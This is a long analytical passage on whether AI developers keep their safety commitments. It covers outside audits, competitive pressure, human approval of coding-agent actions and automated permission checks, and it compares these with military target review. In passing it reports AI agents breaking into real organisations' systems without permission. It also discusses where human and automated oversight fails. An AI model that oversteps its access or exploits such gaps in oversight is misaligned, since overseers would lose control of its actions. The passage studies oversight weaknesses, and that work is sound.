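Independent audits of these promises mostly rely on what companies publish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments, using a rubric and public evidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. The average for protecting models from theft was 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

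Those zeros don't prove that the 11 companies had poor security, since a company may sensibly keep its defences secret. A high score may show only that a company writes good documents. The method is sound for promises to publish something, but decoupling, a gap between documents and practice, may not appear in the documents.

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, a panel of experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. The grades cover safety practices in general, so a company that makes few promises and keeps them can still score badly.

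Anthropic has also audited itself, and in 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Without them, testers can miss a dangerous ability. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work, which is a defensible reason, but this also relaxed a deadline it had missed.

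METR's reviews go deeper because its staff can compare published claims with internal evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that the February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR later issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. This review was effective by the definition used for target review, because the reviewers had enough information and influence to change the result, at least on paper.

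Outside reviewers' access varies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. The company redacted far more of METR's larger study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for carrying out the scaling policy, acknowledged that these redactions made METR's work harder to check.

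Anthropic has also promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether staff followed its main procedures. The review could detect decoupling between written policy and practice, but it will not assess whether the procedures worked.

### If only one company holds back

Anthropic defends its rewrite on the grounds that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

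Whether this is right depends on some quantities that can be written down. Suppose there is one careful developer and one careless rival, and whichever leads will build the first system capable of causing a disaster. The overall risk is then each developer's chance of leading multiplied by the risk from its system. With invented figures:

| What the careful developer does | Its chance of leading | Risk if it leads | Risk if the rival leads | Overall risk |
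|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps racing, with good safeguards | 50% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Holds back | 10% | 0.5% | 3% | 2.75% |
| Keeps racing, with hurried safeguards | 50% | 2.5% | 3% | 2.75% |
| Holds back, and the rival becomes more careful | 10% | 0.5% | 2% | 1.85% |

In the first two rows, holding back makes the world more dangerous, as Anthropic fears. But the advantage of racing disappears if the race makes the careful developer nearly as careless as its rival, or if the rival takes more care once nobody is close behind, as the leader does in the race model. The defence of racing is therefore strongest for a company that is still much safer than its competitors after years of racing them.

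A clause in OpenAI's safety commitments allows weaker requirements if a rival is careless, while Anthropic commits to matching its rivals only if there is strong evidence that they are careful. If each company waits for proof that the other is careful, neither commitment may ever have much effect.

Anthropic takes a similar position in the filing for its sale of shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. He reports that Anthropic also tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI.

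### Telling a reason from an excuse

Competition can excuse a company only from precautions that would make it lose its lead. It can justify refusing to pause for six months, but not describing an estimate of 1.97 as less than two or keeping quiet about a breach of a government portal, because a more candid statement would hardly have helped a competitor. If a company is careless about promises that are easy to keep, its claim that competition prevents it from keeping harder ones deserves less trust.

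If a company's concern about rivals is real, there should also be a record of it. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, if the company relies heavily on the risks rivals pose to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in a report. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve that report. Outsiders should expect to learn which competitor the company had in mind, which safeguards that competitor lacked, and what harm a delay would have done.

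The financial cost of a delay depends greatly on its length. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that Anthropic has $131 billion in cash, so a month's delay would probably not ruin it. OpenAI survived holding back GPT-6.1 for about four weeks. But Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, and a pause of a year or more could endanger it. A company that cites the danger of a long pause as a reason to reject a short one is making an excuse.

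The best evidence of whether competition sets a developer's pace would come from a time when competition eased. A developer that blames its rivals for its pace should slow down once they fall behind, and it should support rules that would slow everyone. Anthropic has called for such rules and has promised in writing to delay if it gains a clear lead with a highly capable model. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing their top models within days of each other, and neither had a large enough lead to test that promise.

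## Human approval of work done by AI agents

An AI developer decides on a major release every few months, but its engineers and customers approve work by AI agents all day. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by editing files and running commands. Many agents ask the user for permission before taking a potentially risky step. A colleague is often supposed to review code that an agent has written before it goes into the product.

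Approving the work of AI agents is the part of AI development that most resembles approving targets nominated by software. In both cases, a machine produces proposals faster than people can study them, and each one needs a person's approval. Delay is obvious because the work stops until someone approves it, but a missed error may stay hidden for months, and the person who approved it may never hear about it.

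### Permission requests

Users approve 97 per cent of permission requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier put the figure at 93 per cent. Most requests are for harmless commands, so careful users would also approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. They do seem to read the plans, though they may reject many because they want something different rather than because the plan is dangerous.

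Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people read approval requests, but did not tell them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

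The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care. Anthropic also published the result while it was replacing these requests with automatic approval by default. Neither point easily explains why the testers got worse as the session went on.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 programmers and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, about 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, and 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some work and decided to read nothing. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the first figure is probably too high and the second too low.

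More time to review an approval request doesn't help much if the request leaves out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't give enough information to judge it, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files.

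Experienced users give agents more freedom. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

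That is partly convincing, but people most often interrupted agents to supply missing technical information or to stop them when they were slow, stuck or doing too much. People watching whether the work is going well may not notice that it is dangerous.

### Code review when the volume triples

Claude now writes most of Anthropic's own code, but the best evidence of how such a change affects reviewers comes from one of the AI developers' customers, an unnamed software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by accepted code changes per engineer. Israel's targeting officers had likewise felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

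A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90 per cent of the changes. The number of changes had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

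Because the total grew so much, it helps to convert these shares into numbers, starting from 100 changes:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a human | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any human | 11 | 99 |

The number of reviews with a comment rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks like a direct measurement of how much careful review people can do. The additional changes were approved without comment or got no human review. Automated review filled part of the gap, rising from about 19 to 84 per cent of changes.

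Quality did not drop suddenly after the company sharply cut human review. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss some defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. The lack of apparent harm so far suggests that either many of the old reviews weren't catching much or the automated ones were good enough.

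The gap is even larger in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counts 33,596 agent-written changes in popular projects. A human left a recorded review on 5,350 of them, or 16 per cent, although other people may have read the code without commenting. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that projects that sometimes skipped review did so for 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests but only 25 per cent of their bug fixes. Review became more common over time.

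When people do review AI-written code, they seem to do it carefully. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds than human-written code. The main weakness is that many changes get no proper review.

It is hard to tell from published figures how long reviewers spend reading. At He's company, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from the first human review to acceptance, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes to other projects were accepted faster than human-written ones. Both measurements include the time a change spends waiting in a queue.

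### A gate or a supervisor

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) take up a distinction between a person whose approval is a necessary step in a process and one who stands outside the process and can stop or correct the system. In their view, only the second person oversees the system. They call the first a gate, and write that a gate people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all".

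This claim is a little too strong. Validating a target is also a gate, and it can work if the reviewer has time and good information. Even Anthropic's testers stopped about one in seven dangerous commands. But the distinction explains why a person can approve hundreds of requests a day without supervising anything.

Faas and colleagues spent three months following eight tutors on a university statistics course who supervised an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The workload was bearable because they could skip most conversations, but they found the work repetitive. After six weeks, seven of the eight said they didn't know whether their feedback had any effect. The researchers used the feedback to change the assistant only once, in week nine.

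The tutors also disagreed about what counted as a mistake, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one chat and wanted the opposite in another. The work became more interesting when new features let tutors choose which conversations to read and discuss them with colleagues, but the doubts about its effect remained.

The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they missed, and eight people are too few to generalise from. It does suggest that moving people from approving each piece of work to a supervising role isn't enough, and that they also need a clear standard and feedback on what their corrections achieved. The American military's reviewers in Iraq and Syria often lacked these too.

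Supervisors who try to check everything end up in the same position as those who must approve every action. In an earlier set of workshops, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI system had graded. This left them under 15 seconds per answer, less than the officer called B. said he spent on each of Lavender's targets. Many participants still tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

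### Letting software approve the routine cases

The usual remedy is to let software approve routine cases and send the rest to people. A simple version confines the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage, and lets it act freely there. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84 per cent.

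In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for most individual users and small teams. The agent can read files and edit those in the current project. An AI model checks most other actions, first quickly and then more carefully if anything looks suspicious. If the model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

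In Anthropic's experiment, the software blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943. Replacing a human check that hardly worked with a better automatic one and announcing the change is an honest way to revise the rules. It is also good for business, since Anthropic reports that customers using automatic approval complete about 25 per cent more code changes.

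In an earlier test, the software wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10 to 30 per cent.

Sorting also raises the share of dangerous actions among those a person reviews. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. With those error rates, the software blocks about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, and lets about 2 dangerous ones through. If all the blocked actions went to a person, about one in six would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 before sorting. People miss far fewer faults when faults are common, so the higher share may help as much as the time saved.

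However, a person can still wrongly approve an action that was correctly sent to them for review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of the 18 actions it proposed went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages.

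| Who decided what to ask about | Requests per person | Share of the excessive actions shown that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: people approved every action | 18 | 40% |
| An AI model | 10 | 46% |
| The users, through rules they set beforehand | 11 | 67% |

The AI model sorted the actions well, sending all seven excessive ones to people for review. With fewer requests to answer, people spent an average of 12 seconds on each, up from 8, but they still approved nearly half of the excessive actions. Some may have wanted the $12 travel insurance that the assistant offered to buy, and no real money or messages were involved. Even so, there is no sign that people became more careful when they had fewer decisions to make.

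People who set their own rules mostly told the assistant to ask them each time, and then said yes when it asked. They may have felt that the rules already protected them.

If people in the earlier example approved 46 per cent of the dangerous actions sent to them, about 4 of the 8 would go ahead. With the 2 that the software missed, that makes about 6 out of 10. Without sorting, people who caught 5 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, would let through 9 or 10. Sorting is a clear improvement in this example, but a person would have approved most of the dangerous actions that still go ahead.

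Sorting errors are harder to notice than human reviewers' errors. Nobody sees the 2 dangerous actions that the software let through, and a fault in the software recurs for every user, whereas tired people miss different things. Automated code review may also be weaker than the permission checks. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects accepted 45 per cent of agents' changes that only software had reviewed and 68 per cent of those that only people had reviewed. The software may have reviewed less promising changes, but its comments were often of little use.

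Loss of practice is a problem that develops more slowly. People who no longer see routine cases have less recent experience of what is normal when they judge difficult ones. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which students with coding agents did better on their first tasks but understood the code less well. Gaube and colleagues point out that a person can take over from a failing system only with enough awareness of the situation. A programmer who has been approving an agent's work for months may not have that awareness, and hiring more reviewers would not quickly restore it.

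### What a wrong approval costs

Most mistakes by coding agents do far less harm than a mistaken air strike because people can undo them. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can usually remove a bad change within minutes of finding it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. This makes it reasonable to tolerate an error rate that would be unacceptable in an air campaign.

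But 0.8 per cent of a million actions is 8,000. Deleted code is easy to restore, but nobody can recall leaked passwords or customers' medical records, and a company without a good backup can lose its data for good. At Anthropic, the automatic check stopped an agent whose commands would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of AI chips. Anthropic's sample also included agents moving reactive chemicals in laboratories, although some of these cases may have been simulated.

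Code that protects other people is also an exception. If an engineer at an AI developer approves a faulty change to the filters that block dangerous requests, the company can reverse the change but can't take back the help the model gave in the meantime. Such faults can last a long time, as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters showed.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Such work is often complex, but in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, a human had some part in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67 per cent on the most complex.

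## Does the lesson carry over? The argument premise by premise

The air campaigns suggest a prediction about AI developers, which rests on an argument in four steps:

1. When demand for targets outran review capacity, effective review fell while formal review stayed in place.
2. The cause was excess demand combined with reviewers who answered to people who wanted speed. Nothing about it was peculiar to war.
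3. AI developers are in the same position.
4. Their effective review will therefore fall while their documents remain.

Several authors have made parts of this argument. MacCleery (2026), in *There Are No Machines of Loving Grace Without People*, starts from the Minab school and finds the same pattern of flawed data, and humans without the time or authority to correct it, wherever people use AI for important decisions. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make the fullest case about AI developers, but they base it on *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes rather than on air campaigns. Sullivan (2026), a law professor at West Point, argues nearly the opposite in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*. He thinks armed forces lack the checks that slow companies down, which would make them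 a poor guide to how companies behave.

### Did effective review really fall?

Journalists investigate strikes that kill children, but they rarely report that a lawyer noticed an old photograph and had a target removed. If the Minab school was the only mistake among the roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, the error rate was 0.1 per cent, which few reviewers in any field could beat.

It may not have been the only one. The New Republic's *U.S. Ignored Rules of Engagement in Iran, New Study Shows* (2026) reports a New York Times count of at least 22 schools and 17 health facilities damaged in five weeks of war. But most of the damage came from strikes in crowded neighbourhoods, and the intended target was usually unclear. Many of these buildings may have been near a target rather than mistaken for one.

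Iraq provides a better denominator. By the US-led coalition's own count, 89 of its more than 14,000 airstrikes there had killed civilians, or about one in 157, according to Democracy Now! (2017). The journalist Azmat Khan and a sociologist investigated 103 strikes in one part of northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed a civilian. At the official rate, they should have found fewer than one such strike:

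103 ÷ 157 ≈ 0.7

They found about 20. Khan told Airwars that the coalition had admitted none of the 75 civilian deaths in the sample. The strikes were all in the area around Qayyarah, which may not represent the rest of the country, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance.

Neither rate measures how often review failed, though. Reviewers can check a strike carefully, foresee civilian deaths and lawfully approve it, while a careless approval may kill nobody. The better evidence for step 1 concerns the checks themselves. For example, the Israeli army halved the corroboration it required for Lavender's targets, and Talon Anvil labelled most of its strikes as self-defence. Reviewers in those systems had less to work with, whatever the casualty count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar test to AI, treating approval as largely formal when a reviewer lacks usable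 evidence, time or the authority to intervene.

The review became hollow but didn't disappear. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes Lavender as automating execution once humans had set the thresholds, but the officers' testimony doesn't support that, since a person still approved each target, however briefly. This matters because the prediction is about companies that keep their checks, and Gaza would be weak evidence for it if the army had openly abolished its own.

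Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* recounts a counterexample from a study by Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe of strikes on time-sensitive targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. British officers led some shifts in the air operations centre and Americans led others. The Americans pressed ahead, while the British went back over the risks before approving a strike, and several times kept the operation from moving too fast. The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. High demand makes weak review likely, but some reviewers resist the pressure.

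### Was hurry the cause?

Those British shifts had both stricter rules of engagement and more cautious leaders, so they can't show which of the two mattered. Nearly all the evidence for step 2 has the same problem.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, offers a rival explanation. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, but under Hegseth it eliminated their positions and scrapped the policies they were carrying out. Crootof blames these cuts and a tolerance for civilian casualties. She also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. People evidently misidentify targets even when they strike fewer than a thousand a day.

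Staff cuts don't really contradict step 2, which is about the ratio of cases to reviewers. Halving the number of reviewers shortens each check as much as doubling the number of targets does. But a force could make such cuts in peacetime, weakening its review for reasons unrelated to the tempo of a campaign.

Looser rules are a bigger problem for the argument because, as Sullivan explains, they can raise the death toll without any failure of review. The law requires expected civilian harm to be weighed against military advantage for each strike, but not for all strikes combined. Suppose a commander may accept two civilian deaths for each target of a certain kind. With 50 such targets, 100 civilians may die, and with 5,000 targets, 10,000 may die, even if every target folder is correct and every lawyer has enough time to review it.

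In the two most recent campaigns, too, tempo was clearly not the main influence on civilian deaths. Israel's campaign in Gaza and the US-Israeli campaign in Iran each averaged about 430 targets a day over roughly the first five weeks. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that the opening days in Iran were about twice as fast as those in Gaza. Yet far more civilians died in Gaza, where the population is much more crowded and the Israeli army had adopted very permissive limits on civilian deaths.

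A fairer test would hold the rules and the place constant and compare busy days with quiet ones. The Center for Civilians in Conflict's *The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop* reports that almost 400 strikes killed at least 252 civilians in Iran on 9 March, the deadliest day one monitoring group had recorded there by late that month. That is about 0.6 deaths per strike. If that rate were consistently lower on days with 100 strikes, haste would be a more convincing explanation, although busy days may also be days when aircraft attack cities.

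The objection therefore holds for casualties, because nobody can say what share of the deaths in Gaza or Iran resulted from hurried review. It is less effective against the narrower claim that hurry weakened the checks. Israeli officers said they lowered Lavender's threshold because of the pace of attacks, and two of CNN's sources said American commanders bypassed warnings for expediency.

Step 2 also claims that nothing about this is peculiar to war, which needs evidence from peacetime. At the software company where code changes tripled, nobody was angry or under fire, yet the share of changes that a human reviewed fell by about a quarter, though quality did not visibly drop. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found signs of normalised deviance in all five industries. The review is weaker support than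 it sounds, because researchers who look for a pattern in dangerous industries are more likely to write about the places where they found it.

### One release against a thousand targets

Step 3 is open to more objections. An AI developer makes a few large release decisions a year, and its leaders can give each one weeks of attention. They also don't have to rely only on a final check. Anthropic has described an approach in which staff run alignment audits at several points during training. These audits test whether a model has picked up aims its developer didn't intend.

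In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) reply that a release is only the last of "potentially hundreds of decisions". Before it, staff decide which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. These decisions are small and frequent, which makes them much more like decisions about target folders than the release is. If staff make 200 of them and get one in 100 badly wrong, the model reaches its final review with two serious mistakes that the reviewers may not know to look for.

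The 737 MAX is a useful case because certifying an airliner is also one large decision that takes years. According to Barkett and colleagues, after Airbus announced a competing aircraft, Boeing chose to modify the old 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new plane. New engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. During development, the software gained more authority and came to depend on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf. When the regulator's own engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

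Competitive pressure can thus make the review of a single product superficial even without a queue of cases. But the objection is partly right. In the worked example with target folders, missed errors grew much faster than volume because reviewers had less time for each folder. That result doesn't carry over to a company with five big releases a year, and doubling the time for five reviews is much easier than doubling it for a thousand. People who approve the work of AI agents do face a large volume of cases, so the air campaigns are a better guide to that kind of review than to the review of releases.

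Developers can also automate tests, which works well for dangers that people already know how to test for. But automation may not give people more time for other dangers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses "oversight gap" to mean the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automating the research could widen this gap, because a company may employ fewer researchers and those who remain may know the code less well, while faster progress gives them more to check. Developers could use the time saved for oversight, but they could equally use it to make models more capable.

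A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers argue that tests of a model can't by themselves justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm. Aviation and medicine also require evidence about the organisation that made the product. A developer that automates every test and reorganises around speed could lose that evidence even if its model passes them all.

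### Rivals who don't shoot

An AI developer that moves slowly loses customers, while an air force that does so may lose pilots or a city. The lower stakes ought to make stopping easier for the developer, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a leading company can stop for a while.

Some doubt that even armed forces are in an AI race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) points out that the usual definition requires abnormal growth in military spending by two or more countries at once, and that spending on military AI was far too low to meet it. The figures are old, and step 3 doesn't depend on that definition, because a developer hurries if it thinks a rival is about to release, whatever either of them spends. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the leaders of the largest AI developers said in September 2026 that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.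 That is a convenient belief for a company, but saying so comes close to admitting that step 3 is right about the pressure.

Sullivan's objection is the hardest to answer. Companies bear the consequences of their mistakes. When a chatbot invents a legal citation, the judge notices, and when a hiring tool discriminates, the applicants sue. Armed forces keep their records secret, and most of the harm from their failures falls on taxpayers and foreign civilians. The Pentagon, in its AI strategy, tells staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than using imperfectly aligned AI. Sullivan says no one can give such an order to the whole private sector. Publicity can hurt companies even more. Albergotti notes that one accident led Uber to shut down its entire self-driving programme.

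Some evidence suggests that companies do look harder for their own failures. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had got into real organisations' systems without permission. American military officials, by contrast, admitted to The New York Times that they had never analysed their civilian casualty assessments together to find out what kept going wrong.

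But the companies Sullivan means are mostly users of AI, such as hospitals. A hospital is cautious because patients it harms can sue. The developer that sold it the model is further removed from the patient and has competitors about to release new models. Developers that sell to the Pentagon may face even less risk because, according to Crootof, military contractors are indemnified against product liability.

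Courts are also a weak deterrent to very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release carries a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage:

Expected harm to the public: $10 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $10 billion

If the company could pay at most $500 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is much smaller:

Expected cost to the company: $500 billion ÷ 1,000 = $500 million

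The developer has a reason to care about only a twentieth of the danger it creates. Sullivan's argument therefore holds for ordinary faults that customers notice, where AI developers probably have better incentives than an air force. The difference is much smaller for rare disasters, which safety frameworks mainly exist to prevent.

Two sources describe influence running the other way, from AI companies to armed forces. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and safety organisations used talk of an arms race to justify lower safety standards, which then made it easier for the military to adopt AI. In *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain*, the essayist chorrocks traces the companies' "Harms Race" into targeting, where AI now performs four of six steps and people judge legality and authorise the strike. If either is right, the campaigns in Gaza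 and Iran are not fully independent evidence about how AI developers will behave, because the AI industry helped shape those campaigns. This matters less for Kosovo, which predated language models.

### Where AI is the harder case

Some differences make the prediction worse for AI. A wrong entry in a target folder endangers the people in one place, but a fault in a released model is present in every copy. The reviewers of the DeepMind safety case list shared faults among the reasons AI systems are unlike human employees, along with their speed and an output that may exceed what people can realistically review. A developer can repair or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, which no one can do with a missile that has been fired. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't repair or withdraw the copies other people hold.

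Rare faults are hard to find before release. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one conversation in a million. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of showing the fault at least once. If the public then has 50 million conversations a day with the model, the fault will appear about 50 times a day.

Other faults may stay hidden however long reviewers look. Satellite pictures showed the fence and the sports field in Minab, and engineers could remove a booster seal and measure the damage. But with AI, as Barkett and colleagues concede, it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning sign. A model may also behave differently once it is in use. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) notes that targeting software can perform acceptably on a fixed benchmark but very differently when hurried people must judge thousands of results. It recommends that the armed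 forces test the software together with its users and the tempo at which they work.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) goes further, arguing that human approval "does not indicate correctness" on research questions without a clear answer, and that mistakes may surface only after a company has deployed a misaligned model. If so, another month with a model might reveal nothing. Target review mostly didn't have this problem, because another hour and a new photograph would probably have revealed a clinic. The problem makes AI more dangerous but also weakens the comparison, because hurry isn't the reason reviewers miss a fault they would miss at any speed.

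### What is left of the conclusion

Step 4 needs rewording even if the other steps are roughly right, because the documents can change too. Developers control their own rules, so they can loosen a commitment openly, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, instead of quietly ignoring it. One could widen the conclusion to say that either the practice will slip or the rule will weaken, but then almost anything would confirm it, since a believer could treat an unchanged rule as a sign of decoupling and a changed one as a sign of surrender.

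Review also seems unlikely to fall in absolute terms, since automated tests have grown enormously and METR now has access to Anthropic that no outsider had in 2023. It is more defensible to say that review will fall behind the work it is supposed to cover, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call "review debt". A developer builds up this debt by training or releasing the next model before it has properly assessed the incidents and open questions left by the last one. Their example is OpenAI, whose engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. That two-month delay is nearly as long as the usual interval between top models.

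The claim worth testing is therefore more modest than step 4. It is that review will lag further behind as releases speed up wherever the reviewers answer to people who want an early release and nobody else can delay the release.

### Predictions an outsider could check

| What to measure | What the argument predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people's testing time per release | It falls when rivals draw level | It holds steady or rises while releases speed up |
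| Exceptions, such as public releases labelled experimental | They make up a growing share of releases | They stay rare, and full review comes before wide use |
| Thresholds | Developers loosen them as models get close | Developers keep or tighten them, or loosen them only after new safety findings |
| Warnings noted and overridden | Staff write warnings down and the release goes ahead unchanged | A fair share of warnings delay or change a release |
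| Reviewers per release | Their number grows more slowly than the work | It grows at least as fast |
| Delay in publishing investigations | Embarrassing findings take longest | Embarrassing findings come out as quickly as flattering ones |

Testing time is the easiest of these to misread. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, but they warn that a long review can be inadequate and a short one excellent. Shorter testing would be harmless if testers still caught as many deliberately planted faults as before. Finding this release after release would be strong evidence against the argument.

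Exceptions should be counted as a share of releases, because a company that releases twice as many models will probably make more exceptions without becoming laxer. The count must also include changes of label, such as Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental", which a tally of admitted exceptions would have missed.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether a company's changes to its thresholds reflect learning or drift. They propose coding every published revision as stricter or looser and comparing dates to see whether the revisions follow new safety findings, as expected if the company is learning, or competitors' moves, as expected if it is drifting.

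The dates alone won't be enough at the pace of 2026. If a rival releases a top model every 70 days, 43 per cent of all days fall within 30 days after one of its releases. With two such rivals on unrelated schedules, the figure is 67 per cent:

1 − (40 ÷ 70)² ≈ 0.67

Chance alone would then make two-thirds of a company's rule changes appear to follow a rival's move. The direction of the changes would be more telling. If there is drift, the company should loosen its rules more often, and cite fewer test results, in changes made soon after a rival's release than in changes made at other times.

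Outsiders mostly can't see when a developer overrides a warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers record who overrode each one, and they consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge more informative than the number of releases stopped. Ten reported warnings and four changed decisions would show that a company's reviewers can alter the outcome, whereas a report of no overrides could mean either that its models are excellent or that its staff have given up writing warnings down.

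The number of reviewers is easier to estimate. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) point out that job advertisements and professional networks reveal changes in a company's safety staffing, and that anyone can compare its public commitments with what it deploys. They also report that as agents prove useful, the people supervising them check less critically. A headcount could easily miss this, since a company could double its reviewers and get less review from each.

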